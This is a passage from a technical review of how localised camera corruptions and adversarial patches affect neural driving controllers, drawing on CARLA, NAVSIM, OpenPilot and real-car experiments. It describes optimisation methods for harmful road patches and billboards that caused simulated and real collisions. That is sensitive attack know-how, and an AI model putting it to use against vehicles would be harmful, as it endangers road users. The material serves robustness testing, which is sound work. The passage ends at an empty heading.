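| Tile | Black | Mean colour | Texture copied from nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left corner, showing the bonnet | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Lane edge, showing a white line | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
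| Sky | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At the lane edge, every fill hides the line and changes the steering, so the network is probably using the line. That tile also fails the content criterion. The corner contains nothing a driver needs, and only the black square has much effect there, so this hypothetical controller reacts to blackness in an irrelevant place. A map made only with black squares wouldn't show this difference, and would make the lane edge look like the worst problem, with the corner close behind. The next step would be to try real mud in the corner, since mud is seldom pure black with straight edges.

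With five fills and 1,000 frames, the sweep takes 600,000 runs, which a small network can finish in 100 minutes at 10 milliseconds per run. A large vision-language-action model that needs a second per run would take almost a week, so a tester might begin with larger tiles and subdivide only those that change the output.

A sweep can also miss faults. If a sensitive spot lies where four tiles meet, corrupting any one tile covers only part of it and may have little effect, so it helps to repeat the sweep with the grid shifted by half a tile in both directions. Some tiles may also be harmful only when corrupted in pairs, and 120 tiles make 7,140 pairs to test. Larger tiles catch some of these combinations, but only when the two places are close together.

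The sweep can also produce false alarms. If an unaffected tile has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, about six of the 120 will exceed it by luck. The tester should check every flagged tile on frames that weren't in the first sweep.

### Rectangles in DeepXplore

*DeepXplore* (2017) describes an early tool that put small rectangles on driving frames. The researchers trained three steering networks, all based on DAVE-2, on more than 100,000 images from a public driving dataset. The tool altered frames until one network's output differed from the others'. It could change the lighting, alter the pixels inside a single small rectangle, or add several tiny dark rectangles to imitate dirt on the lens.

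The tool started from 2,000 images for each network and made the whole image lighter or darker. It found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 altered images on which the networks disagreed. *DeepXplore* also gives examples of rectangles that make such networks disagree, but it doesn't report how often they do.

The rectangles are also closer to adversarial patches than to randomly placed dirt, because the tool calculated which pixel changes would make the networks disagree and altered the frame accordingly. If two networks steer left and one steers right, the majority may be wrong, so a tester still needs the human driver's steering or some other reference to identify errors.

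The paper points out that small changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same cause, so the number of failures is a poor measure on its own. If corrupting the same corner of the image disturbs the steering in 500 consecutive frames of a sweep, those failures are probably all one fault.

### How large is a large change?

A steering change of one degree or a path shift of 10 cm is hard to interpret without a baseline. The minimum baseline is the variation between clean runs. AutoVLA includes some randomness, and when Guo and Song ran it twice on the same clean scenes, the final planned positions differed by about 0.1 metres on average, so a smaller change under corruption means little. DAVE-2 has no such randomness, so the tester can instead use the ordinary variation in steering between neighbouring clean frames.

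A tester can also compare the corruption with a change that should affect the driving. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017), researchers identified the parts of the image that seemed to matter most to PilotNet and shifted only those parts sideways. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much more than when they shifted only the background. The response to shifting the whole image can therefore serve as a scale for the corruption's effect. If mud in one corner changes the steering half as much as shifting the whole image by 20 pixels, the effect is large.

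Yang and colleagues used a pedestrian for the same purpose. They took 246 real scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two altered versions of each, one without the pedestrian and one made to look like night. They measured the change in the plan as

D(X, Y) = (1/N) Σ ‖Xₜ − Yₜ‖

where X and Y are the plans before and after the edit, and N is the number of moments compared over 2.5 seconds. For the six models, removing the pedestrian moved the plan further than the change in lighting in only 4% to 23% of scenes.

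The lighting edit darkened and tinted every pixel and added noise. Before the tint, a grey pixel at half brightness dropped to about a tenth of full brightness. The figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of localised corruption. It is also debatable whether the edit was irrelevant to driving, since people may reasonably drive more slowly in the dark. However, three of the models planned to drive 12% to 37% faster, which is hard to defend.

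To check that their editing software wasn't causing the effects they measured, Yang and colleagues pasted patches of its output onto empty road. The patches had only 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian, which is some evidence that a small, irrelevant change can have little influence on these models. But the software is designed to produce patches that blend in, so mud or a black square could have a larger effect.

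The pedestrian's effect on the plan is also a poor baseline for judging corruptions in these models. In most of the scenes the car was standing still, so the right plan often didn't depend on the pedestrian. The researchers therefore ran the scenes again with the car's input speed set to 4 and 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. When the pedestrian was visible, the plan clearly changed to avoid them in only 15 of those cases, or 1.9%. The pedestrian has so little effect that even a harmless corruption can look important by comparison. If a pedestrian moves the plan by 2 cm and a smear moves it by 5 cm, the smear has two and a half times the effect, but 5 cm rarely matters on the road.

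It is therefore worth converting the change into a distance as well. For a car that would otherwise go straight, an extra front-wheel angle δ held for time t moves it sideways by about

½ · (tan δ / L) · (vt)²

where v is the speed and L is the distance between the front and rear axles. With L = 2.8 metres and a speed of 20 km/h, the invented 2.4 degrees for the black corner tile would move the car 0.23 metres in one second and 0.92 metres in two. The 0.1 degrees for the copied texture would move it only 4 cm in two seconds. The larger drift could take a car out of a narrow lane, but only if the controller keeps making the same error as the view changes, and recorded frames can't settle that.

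## Driving with the corruption in place

A steering error on a recorded frame matters only if the car would follow it long enough to put it in danger. In a closed-loop test, the controller can try to correct the error. The outcome depends on how quickly the error moves the car sideways and on whether the corruption also weakens the correction.

### From steering error to sideways drift

Suppose a car is driving straight along its lane when a corruption adds an error δ to the angle of its front wheels. If the distance between the axles is L, the car starts to follow a circle of radius L/tan δ, or about L/δ for a small angle in radians. At speed v its heading changes by vδ/L radians per second, so after time t it points vδt/L radians away from the lane. Its sideways speed is v times that angle. Adding up the sideways speed from the start to time t gives the offset

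y ≈ v²δt²/(2L)

which is the formula for converting a sweep's steering changes into distances, with δ in place of tan δ. The table uses L = 2.8 metres and a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5 metre lane, which leaves 0.85 metres on each side.

| Speed | Error at the front wheels | Offset after 1 s | Offset after 2 s | Time to reach the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2° | 0.19 m | 0.77 m | 2.1 s |
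| 100 km/h | 0.5° | 1.2 m | 4.8 m | 0.8 s |

Since vt is the distance travelled, s, the offset is also δs²/(2L), so the same error pushes the car equally far off line over 20 metres of road at any speed. A faster car has less time to correct it, though. With 30 camera frames per second, a car receives a new frame every 19 cm at 20 km/h and every 93 cm at 100 km/h.

The formula assumes a constant speed, an error that appears instantly and tyres that don't slip. In most cars, tyre slip makes the turn gentler at motorway speeds, so the 100 km/h figures are somewhat high. The angle is that of the front wheels, so with a typical steering ratio of about 15 to 1, an error of 2 degrees corresponds to 30 degrees at the steering wheel.

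How far a steering error moves the car depends heavily on how long the error lasts. When Lambertenghi and colleagues corrupted recorded frames for the Passat's network, all but one kind of corruption produced at least one steering error of more than a sixth of a turn of the steering wheel, or about 4 degrees at the front wheels. At 20 km/h, a 4-degree error lasting a single frame would turn the car by about a quarter of a degree and shift it sideways by 5 cm over the next two seconds. If the error lasted the full two seconds, the car would shift by 1.5 metres.

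### When feedback corrects the error

A controller that has learned to return to the middle of the lane will resist the drift. Maanpää, Taher and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions*, trained a network similar to PilotNet for a Ford Mondeo and taught it to recover in much the same way as the DAVE-2 team. Two side cameras, each 39 cm from the central one, recorded what the road would look like if the car were off centre. For those images the researchers changed the steering-wheel angle that the network had to learn from θ to

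θ − 0.52d

where d is the distance from the lane centre in metres. If the angle is in radians, as the size of the number suggests, the network learns to turn the steering wheel about 30 degrees for each metre of displacement, or 2 degrees at the front wheels.

Now add a constant bias b from a smear on the lens. On a straight road the front-wheel angle is roughly −ky + b, where y is the offset and k is the strength of the correction. The car drifts until the two terms cancel, at

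y = b/k

A real controller must also react to the car's heading, or the car would weave from side to side. That reaction disappears once the car is parallel to the lane, so it doesn't change where the car settles. With k at 2 degrees per metre, a bias of 1 degree leaves the car half a metre off centre. Without feedback, the same bias would carry the car 2.4 metres sideways in five seconds at 20 km/h.

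So a persistent bias can cause a crash if b/k is larger than the room available. With a bias of 2 degrees, the car would settle one metre off centre, which is already over the line in the example lane. The corruption can also reduce k. If the smear covers part of the image that the network uses to estimate the car's position, it may halve the correction, and the car then settles twice as far out. If it removes the correction, even a tiny bias eventually takes the car off the road, as in the formula without feedback.

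The correction may also fail at larger offsets. The side cameras in the Mondeo showed the road from 39 cm off centre, so a bias that would settle the car half a metre off centre gives the network views that are rarer in its training data, and its response to them may be weaker or wrong. A bend leaves less margin for error because the car has to turn by the right amount at the right time, and a late correction may not prevent a collision.

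Smoothing the steering doesn't help much with persistent corruption. Maanpää and colleagues passed the network's output through a moving average and blocked unusually rapid steering movements. Both can suppress a brief jump, but a moving average leaves a constant bias unchanged. Dirt that stays in the same place in the image is therefore more worrying in this respect than an equally strong mark fixed in the scene, which the car leaves behind after a few seconds. The mark can still do harm if the car reaches the edge of the road before passing it.

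### Collisions in CARLA

In *On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Secci and Ceccarelli (2020), who compiled the catalogue of camera failures, also tested a CARLA controller in a closed loop. The controller planned five waypoints from the car's speed and one front camera image of 384 by 160 pixels.

The experiment included 150 runs with each of 31 corruptions and 150 with a clean camera, 4,800 in all. A third of the runs followed a straight road, a third included one turn, and a third were longer trips through a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Every run used the same random seed so that other road users started in the same places. A run ended when the car collided, reached its destination or ran out of time.

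The car collided in 4 of its 150 runs with a clean camera, all on the longer trips, and in 5 with a single black pixel at the bottom right of the image. That difference is far too small to attribute to the pixel. Reliably detecting even a doubling of the clean collision rate would take around 850 runs with each camera, though perhaps fewer if the paired runs are very similar.

Condensation was much worse. The car collided in 18 of 51 runs in cloudy, wet conditions and 13 of 48 in heavy rain, compared with three collisions in those 99 runs with a clean camera. Secci and Ceccarelli also list one of their two broken lenses among the worst failures. But that lens isn't among the five corruptions with the most collisions in any weather, so some of its failures were probably timeouts, which they treated as safe.

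These results don't isolate a small region of the image. The software blended a picture of condensation, dirt or cracks with the whole frame, which can change pixels far from the visible marks. The dead pixels are a cleaner test, although a grid of them is spread across the frame.

The paper is inconsistent about those grids. Its discussion gives 50 dead pixels, 0.08% of the image, as an example of a small fault that can deceive the controller. But its results list only one collision in 51 sunny runs with that fault, the same as with a clean camera. In heavy rain, the controller had one collision in 48 runs with 200 dead pixels, again matching the clean camera. In cloudy weather, it had at most one collision in 51 runs with either 1,000 dead pixels or ten black lines across the whole image, compared with two for the clean camera. The collision counts are better evidence than the discussion,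 and they suggest that the controller handled these faults well. Its training had partly prepared it for them by including images with randomly missing pixels.

Weather also changed the ranking. One of the ice overlays caused 3 failures in sunny conditions and 22 in the other two, so it would have seemed fairly harmless if tested only in sunshine.

### Low sun on real roads

Maanpää and colleagues tested their Mondeo on public roads with a safety driver, who took over whenever the steering seemed unreliable. On a 9.5 km road with steep curves and unclear lane markings, the network that used only a camera needed 21 interventions. A network that used only lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, needed 14. On a gravel road, the camera network needed 3 interventions and the lidar network needed none.

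During the tests on the first road, the low sun overexposed the wet surface in the image and caused lens flares. Overexposure also caused most of the driver's interventions on gravel when the camera network was driving. These image faults disturbed a learned controller during real driving. However, overexposure can affect much of the frame, and the driver intervened before it was clear whether the car would crash. Maanpää and colleagues estimate that the intervention counts could be off by one, because the driver couldn't judge every situation in the same way.

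### Corrupting the Passat's camera feed

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the most thorough test with a real car. They drove with real mud on the windscreen, and they also added artificial corruptions to the Passat's camera images while it was moving. Software altered each frame before it reached the network, so the network steered from the corrupted image while the people in the car could still see the road normally.

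The researchers had 41 kinds of camera corruption, each with five levels of severity. Five kinds took longer than the 33 milliseconds available per frame, so they left those out of the driving tests. They started each of the other 36 at the highest severity and worked down until the car completed the route. About 15 of the 36 caused a failure at the highest severity. The route was shortened to include only two turns, and the car drove at a fixed 20 km/h, so the network only had to steer.

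They sorted failures into five types:

- An erratic start, with steering so unstable that the run could not begin.
- Understeer, in which the car turned too little and drifted towards the outside of a bend.
- Oversteer, in which it turned too sharply.
- Leaving the road or lane on a straight section.
- A collision with a stationary obstacle such as a parked car.

The first four corruptions in the table cover only part of the image, though the splatter and raindrops may be scattered across it. The others change the whole frame. The error on recorded frames is the mean squared change in steering, averaged over all five severity levels.

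| Corruption | Error on recorded frames | Highest severity completed | Failures at higher severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout (removes part of the image) | 1.62 | 2 | Understeer at 3, erratic start at 4 and 5 |
| Object overlay | 0.25 | 2 | Oversteer at 3, 4 and 5 |
| Splatter | 0.59 | 3 | Erratic start at 4 and 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 5 | None |
| False colour | 1.76 | 2 | Collision at 3, 4 and 5 |
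| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 2 | Oversteer at 3, 4 and 5 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 2 | Oversteer at 3, 4 and 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 4 | Collision at 5 |
| Greyscale | 0.12 | 5 | None |

Three of the four partial corruptions stopped the car from completing the route, but none of their eight failures was a collision. Four were erratic starts, three were oversteer and one was understeer. Either kind of steering error could still easily cause a crash on a street with parked cars. The paper doesn't specify how far the car would have gone if the run had continued.

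The erratic starts are also hard to interpret. The corruption was already in the image when the network took control, so unstable steering prevented the drive from starting. Mud can also land on a lens at full speed, so a useful follow-up would let the car drive normally, then add the splatter halfway along a straight and, in a separate test, just before a bend.

Lambertenghi and colleagues don't report how much of the frame each severity covered, or where, which is the larger problem for judging localised corruption. The cutout could have hidden the edge of the road or a parked car, and a human driver might then have struggled too. The failures show that removing or covering part of the image can make this controller miss a turn, but that part may have been large or relevant to the driving. The corruptions came from the PerturbationDrive software library, so another team could run it on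 sample frames and count the altered pixels at each severity.

It would also help to know whether the covered region stayed in the same place. In the runs that the car completed, the average change between successive steering commands was 10.5 with the cutout, 11.6 with the splatter and 3.3 with the raindrops. The jumpy steering with the cutout would make sense if the software put it somewhere new in each frame, but real dirt mostly stays still. A fixed patch might cause a steadier error, which feedback would have to counteract for the whole drive.

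The researchers also measured how far the car strayed from a set of normal drives, leaving out the last 5 metres (0.9 seconds) before each failure so that the failure itself would not dominate the average. With the cutout, the average distance was 0.75 in the run the car completed and 0.91 before the understeer failure, so the car was probably drifting for a while before it failed. With the object overlay, the average was 0.55 in both cases, which suggests a sudden failure.

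The raindrop run, which averaged 1.11 with smooth steering, isn't good evidence that the car settled off centre under a constant bias. The same network averaged 1.18 with a clean windscreen on the longer version of the route, and there is no clean figure for the shorter version used in the raindrop run.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also found that failures in the camera tests clustered at five places, three of them in the middle of the route. The group of corruptions that includes cutout, splatter and object overlay contributed mostly to the loss of control there. Near the same turn, with some of the weather and colour corruptions, the car steered too little, and feedback began to correct it too late to stop it drifting into the parked cars. Tests for such faults should include bends and obstacles, because a controller with the same error might get through a straight, empty road.

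### Recorded frames as a guide to driving

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the two kinds of test for each corruption and severity to see whether recorded frames could have predicted these failures. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the cases on each measure and checks how well the rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no overall relationship and −1 for opposite rankings.

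The correlation between recorded-frame error and failure on the road was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.64. The largest single steering error correlated with failure about as strongly, at 0.55. Recorded frames are therefore some help in choosing which corruptions to try in a car, but they can't replace the drive, since none of the five cases with the highest recorded-frame error was among the top five for failure.

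The four partial corruptions rank differently by recorded-frame error than by harm in driving. Cutout caused the largest recorded-frame error, followed by raindrops, splatter and object overlay. In driving, object overlay was as harmful as cutout, since both caused failures from severity 3 upwards, and raindrops were the least harmful. The rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.1. Four cases are too few to estimate the general relationship, but a tester who skipped object overlay because of its low recorded-frame error would have missed one of the two most harmful of these corruptions.

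A mean squared error of 0.25 isn't negligible either. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured steering in radians at the steering wheel, so 0.25 means a typical error of half a radian there, or about 2 degrees at the front wheels. Mean squared error is the same whether the errors build up in one direction or cancel out, which is one reason it poorly predicts how well a controller drives.

The lack of overlap in the top five is less striking than it sounds. The total number of drives allows only about one run per corruption and severity, so each case either failed or didn't. Around 36 camera cases failed and are tied for first place in the ranking by failure, so any choice of five among them is somewhat arbitrary. The confidence interval for the correlation may also be too narrow, because a corruption that failed several times contributed several cases to the comparison, and these are unlikely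 to be independent.

### How far the Passat results go

One successful run is weak evidence of safety. A car that crashes in half of all drives under a corruption would still complete a single drive half the time. The network completed its one run with artificial raindrops at the highest severity, but it failed to complete any of the three runs with real raindrops in the separate retraining experiment. The longer route in that experiment may explain part of the difference, but the artificial drops may also have been a poor imitation of real ones. Repeating the run at each severity ten or twenty times would be more informative than adding ten more kinds of corruption.

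The tests also used only one car, one street and one network based on DAVE-2. A controller that uses several frames or cameras might cope better with a smear, or it might fail in ways that DAVE-2 can't. The Passat results don't show which is more likely.

The researchers trained the network on the same street, though in a different season and with different parked cars. That should have made the task easier, so its failures probably don't come from an unfamiliar route. The low speed also gave it more frames per metre to correct an error than faster traffic would. But the street had no lane markings, and these might have helped the network judge its position. No human drivers steered from the same corrupted frames, so there is no direct human comparison for the driving criterion.

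### Crashes investigated by the US regulator

A crash on a public road caused by a small patch of dirt on a camera would be stronger evidence that the fault matters in practice. The most likely place to find one is the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD). FSD steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision, and it relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead.

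The investigation began in October 2024 after four reported crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) concerns driving in reduced visibility from causes such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The agency had identified nine crashes by March 2026, when it completed the first stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD didn't detect the poor visibility, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's replies, the agency found more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

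None of these documents traces a crash to a partly obscured camera. Fog and dust usually affect much of the image. Glare can affect only part of it, but the documents don't describe how much of the image it covered in any crash. These conditions also make driving harder for people, so the crashes aren't evidence that the software reacted to something a human driver would have ignored.

NHTSA has since moved its investigation to a more detailed stage, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and adds six recent incidents that may be related. The agency's main concern is whether the software detects poor camera visibility and warns the driver in time. Tesla concluded that an updated detection system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It also reported gaps in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore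 only weak evidence that such crashes don't happen.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, NHTSA asked Tesla about a December 2024 software update whose release notes mentioned improvements to camera cleaning and the handling of occlusions. The letter doesn't connect the update to any particular crash. NHTSA also asked for video from the crashes, which might show whether anything was on the lens. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September 2026 to answer both requests.

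## Searching for the most harmful patch

A controller can drive safely through thousands of random mud patterns and still crash because of a small patch unlike any of them. If 1,000 random patches cause no failures, up to about 0.3% of the patches the software could have generated may still be harmful, at 95% confidence. The test gives no information about patches the software never generates.

In a simplified network, a worst-case pattern can move the steering far more than a random one. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels on DAVE-2's input, about 2% of the area, contains 768 colour values. Suppose a tester raises or lowers each value by a fixed amount, and each change moves the steering 0.01 degrees left or right. In the worst case, every change steers the same way, and the total is 7.7 degrees. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total is √768 × 0.01, or 0.28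 degrees. About one random pattern in 3,000 would move the steering by more than 1 degree, and fewer than one in a trillion by more than 2 degrees.

Real networks don't simply add up the effects of pixels, and real mud changes neighbouring pixels together, so the true gap may be larger or smaller. The tester has to search for the worst pattern to measure it.

### Stating the search

The tester looks for the pattern p and the place l that give the highest value of

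Eᵥ[J(C(A(xᵥ, p, l)))]

where xᵥ is the clean view from viewpoint v, A adds the patch as it would appear from there, C is the controller, J scores the harm and Eᵥ is the average over viewpoints. The tester also sets a maximum size and a list of allowed patterns and places. To find task-irrelevant changes, the list should leave out any place or pattern that fails the content criterion.

The size limit should be a share of the frame for dirt on the lens, but in metres for a mark on the road.

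A patch optimised without averaging over viewpoints may work only from one exact position. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore shifted the simulated image by up to 5%, blurred the billboard and varied the brightness while they optimised the billboard's picture (*Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, 2019). They found this variation critical to the attack's success.

Using crashes as the objective J makes the search difficult. If the first hundred patches cause none, they all score zero, and nothing indicates what to try next. Testers usually maximise a continuous quantity instead, such as the change in steering, and then check in a closed-loop test whether the car crashes.

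### Gradient search and Bayesian search

Gradient search, the usual way to make an adversarial patch, adjusts all the pixels at once using the gradient, which is the rate at which J changes with each pixel. This makes very detailed patterns practical. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) optimised patches of 256 by 256 pixels, each with 196,608 colour values, in roughly 10 to 15 minutes per patch on one graphics card.

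The method needs the harm to change smoothly as the pixels change, and in many controllers it doesn't. The planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked score a fixed list of candidate paths and choose the best. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero. During the search, the researchers replaced the choice with an average of all the candidates, weighted towards those with high scores, but they used the real choice to measure the results.

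Bayesian search needs only the ability to run the controller and score the outcome, so it can treat the network, any rules after it and the simulator as one closed box. From the patches tried so far, it predicts a score μ for each untried patch, with an uncertainty σ. If the best score so far is b, the expected improvement from trying a new patch is

(μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose b is 10. A patch with a predicted score of 9 and an uncertainty of 1 has an expected improvement of 0.08, while one with a predicted score of 7 and an uncertainty of 4 has 0.52. The search tries the second patch, because its score could turn out to be much higher than predicted.

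Bayesian search works best with a few adjustable numbers, such as the position and angle of a line. Gradient search can handle a full image but usually relies on a simplified version of the driving. A tester with full access can use gradients to find a pattern on recorded frames, test it in a closed loop, and then use Bayesian search to adjust its position and size.

Either search can miss the most harmful patch, so the harm it finds is a lower limit on the harm a patch can cause. A report that a search found no harmful patch should therefore state how many trials the tester ran, from how many starting patterns, and what they knew about the controller.

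### Dark lines on a simulated road

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues used Bayesian search to find harmful patterns of dark lines painted on the road in the CARLA simulator. They tested two controllers supplied with CARLA, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, and focused on the imitation-trained one because it drove better. The patterns were a single line (two adjustable numbers), a pair of parallel lines (three) or two lines at independent angles (four).

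Trying every combination on a coarse grid would have taken 12,960 runs for the two independent lines. The paper estimates that this would take about 45 days for one stretch of road, although its figure of 20 to 40 seconds per run implies three to six days. The Bayesian search began with 400 random patterns and used the results to choose 600 more. It found more harmful patterns in 1,000 runs than either random or grid search.

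The table gives results for those 600 guided runs with three harm measures. The first figure in each cell is the share of runs with a collision, and the second is the share in which the car entered the opposite lane.

| Harm measure | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 0% / 82% | 0% / 1% | 10% / 25% |
| Distance from the normal path | 0% / 35% | 3% / 76% | 24% / 40% |
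| Total difference from normal steering | 0% / 99.8% | 8% / 77% | 95% / 100% |

With the best measure, 95% of the guided runs on the right turn ended in a collision. That rate may not hold for a dark line at a random place, because the search kept returning to patterns like those that had already worked. On the left turn, there were lane departures but no collisions or departures from the road.

The choice of measure mattered a lot on the straight road. The controller had learned to recover after a disturbance, so it steered one way and then back, and the two movements cancelled in the sum. A tester who used only the sum would have found 99% of the guided runs safe and might have passed the controller.

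Boloor and colleagues also investigated why right turns were so easy to disrupt, by tracing the network's strongest internal responses back to the image. On a normal right turn, these came mainly from the curve of the double yellow line, and the steering output was 0.58 to the right. With the dark lines present, they came mainly from those lines, and the output was 0.18 to the left. This pattern resembled a normal left turn, where the strongest responses came from the kerb. The researchers suggest that the network responded to the dark lines partly as it would to a kerb, and steered away from them. That would also help explain the lack of collisions on left turns, where steering left is correct. However, they show only one frame for each case, and similar-looking responses don't prove that the network treated the lines as a kerb.

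The researchers write that human drivers could easily ignore the lines, but they didn't test this with people. Many of the lines, like other dark marks on a clearly marked road, would probably meet the content criterion. This makes the experiment one of the closest to the fault in question, although the paper doesn't report how much of the frame the lines covered.

### Billboards beside the road

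A billboard doesn't change the road surface, so it is a good test of whether a controller can ignore something irrelevant. In *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, Patel and colleagues, like Boloor and colleagues, used CARLA and the same published imitation controller design. They searched for pictures that minimised the difference between the network's steering and the steering needed to follow a path they had chosen. Each new picture changed where the simulated car went, so they recalculated its position and added the new view to the search.

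A single still picture made the car go straight towards the billboard instead of turning right, both in normal light and at dusk. No still picture worked on a car driving straight, but a video that changed as the car approached made it turn into the opposite lane. When the researchers replayed the video in heavy rain with other traffic, the car hit another car and a two-wheeler.

Both teams found right turns easier to disrupt than straight driving, but they attacked the same type of controller, so this may not hold for other types. Patel and colleagues also show only a few runs and give no success rate. An attack using a billboard that adapts to each car is much harder to carry out than one using a still picture, and mud on a lens can't adapt.

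The earlier *DeepBillboard* (2018) used recorded videos instead of a driving car. It included recordings of abnormal driving to imitate what the camera would see once the billboard had misled the controller. This covers more viewpoints than normal recordings do, but the test is still open-loop.

### A patch that bends the lane

A wrong output on a single frame hardly moves a real car, so a patch has to keep misleading the network as the car moves. Sato and colleagues calculated the effect of a single frame for OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that they attacked with simulated dirty road patches. OpenPilot uses a neural network to detect the lane lines. Separate software steers along the middle of the lane and can turn the steering by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. Even if the network's output on one frame called for a 90-degree turn, a car travelling at 72 km/h would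 move sideways by only 0.3 millimetres before the next frame.

The search therefore had to account for the car's changing position. Like the DAVE-2 team, Sato and colleagues warped recorded frames to show what the camera would see after each steering error. The steering software had no usable gradient, so they chose patterns that bent the path between the detected lane lines as sharply as possible.

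The researchers tested the attack on 40 short recordings of real driving, trying to push the car left and right in each. An attempt succeeded if the car moved far enough sideways to leave its lane within 2.5 seconds, which meant 0.735 metres on a motorway or 0.285 metres on a local road. The attack succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how visible they allowed the dirt to be, and pushed the car that far in about 0.9 seconds on average.

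Two simpler attacks succeeded much less often than the full search. One optimised the patch for varied positions and angles but used only a single frame, and the other drew an extra white line. With a patch area 12 metres long, the full search succeeded in 66% of cases, the single-frame search in none and the white line in 2.5%. At 36 metres, the figures were 100%, 50% and 54%. A tester who relied on the single-frame search could have concluded that a 12-metre patch was harmless. Neither simpler attack used random dirt, so the comparison doesn't show how much more harmful the optimised dirt was than ordinary dirt.

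These patches also aren't small. For a camera 1.1 metres above the road with a focal length of 1000 pixels, a patch 5.4 metres wide that stretches from 7 to 43 metres ahead covers about 59,000 pixels, or 15% of a frame the size of the Passat's. The corruption is localised, but it covers most of the road in front of the car.

Sato and colleagues then tested whether leaving the lane would lead to a crash. In a driving simulator, they used a patch 70 metres long, started the car from 18 positions on each of two roads, and ran each case ten times. The car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in all 360 runs.

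They also drove a real Toyota Camry, which hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The car's automatic emergency braking never activated, and its collision warning sounded in only five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. There was no patch on the road. The researchers fed the false lane positions from the simulator directly into the car's software, bypassing the network that processes the camera image, so the trials don't show that a patch on a real road would have produced those positions.

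A separate experiment fills part of that gap. The team pointed OpenPilot's own camera at a 1:12 scale model of the road and patch, and the software output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees predicted by the search. Without the patch, the output was 0.9 degrees to the right. But the camera stood still, so the test doesn't measure how errors build up during driving.

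### Is it the pattern or the patch?

Like a black square, an optimised patch can cause a failure by hiding part of the scene or by looking unfamiliar. Comparing it with a random pattern of the same size in the same place separates these effects from the effect of the optimised pattern. Wong and colleagues made this comparison with TCP, one of three CARLA Leaderboard entries they attacked. The car stopped when an optimised patch was on the road, but drove on when there was random noise in the same place or a patch optimised without allowing for the simulator's lighting and colours. Each test gave the same result in all three repeats.

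Optimised patches also made the other two entries, NEAT and Rails, stop needlessly. Such a stop could cause a crash if another car were close behind.

Bouzidi and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale, using four planners in the NAVSIM benchmark. They pasted the patch onto the nearest vehicle 5 to 10 metres away, at half the vehicle's width and height in the image, so it covered about a quarter of the box around the vehicle. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

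| Planner | Clean | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patch covers part of a road user, so it doesn't strictly meet the content criterion. But the random patch hides just as much of the vehicle and barely changes the results for three of the planners. Most of the increase with the optimised patch must therefore come from its pattern, which would be unlikely to make a human driver hit a van.

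The random patch may have had a small effect on DiffusionDrive. In a separate test on a single recorded drive, DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 16.7% to 25% with the random patch and to 33.3% with the optimised one. Bouzidi and colleagues write that random patches left every planner's collision rate unchanged in this test, which contradicts their figures. But all the rates are multiples of one twelfth, so the rise with the random patch may be a single extra collision in a dozen scenes.

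Their "attack success rate" is a poor measure of danger because it counts any drop in a planner's overall score, however slight. Even the random patches succeeded by this measure in 42% to 55% of the recorded drives. On GTRS-Aug, the optimised patch succeeded in 51% of drives and the random one in 48%, yet the optimised patch more than tripled the collision rate.

The team optimised a new patch for each recorded drive and then measured its effect on scenes from that same drive, so the patches could have less effect on unseen roads. The planners also could not correct their mistakes in NAVSIM, which further limits what can be concluded from these results.

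These planners choose the path with the highest score, which may explain how a modest change in the image can cause a large change in the plan. If the best safe path scores 5.10 and a dangerous one scores 5.00, lowering the first score by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 is enough to make the planner switch to the dangerous path, even if the two paths are metres apart.

Bouzidi and colleagues express this as a condition on the gap m between the two scores. If changing the network's internal features by an amount r can move any score by at most Lr, a switch requires 2Lr > m. This condition is necessary for a switch but not sufficient, although they present it as sufficient. L is an upper limit, so the scores may change by much less than Lr.

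### Rules that overrule the network

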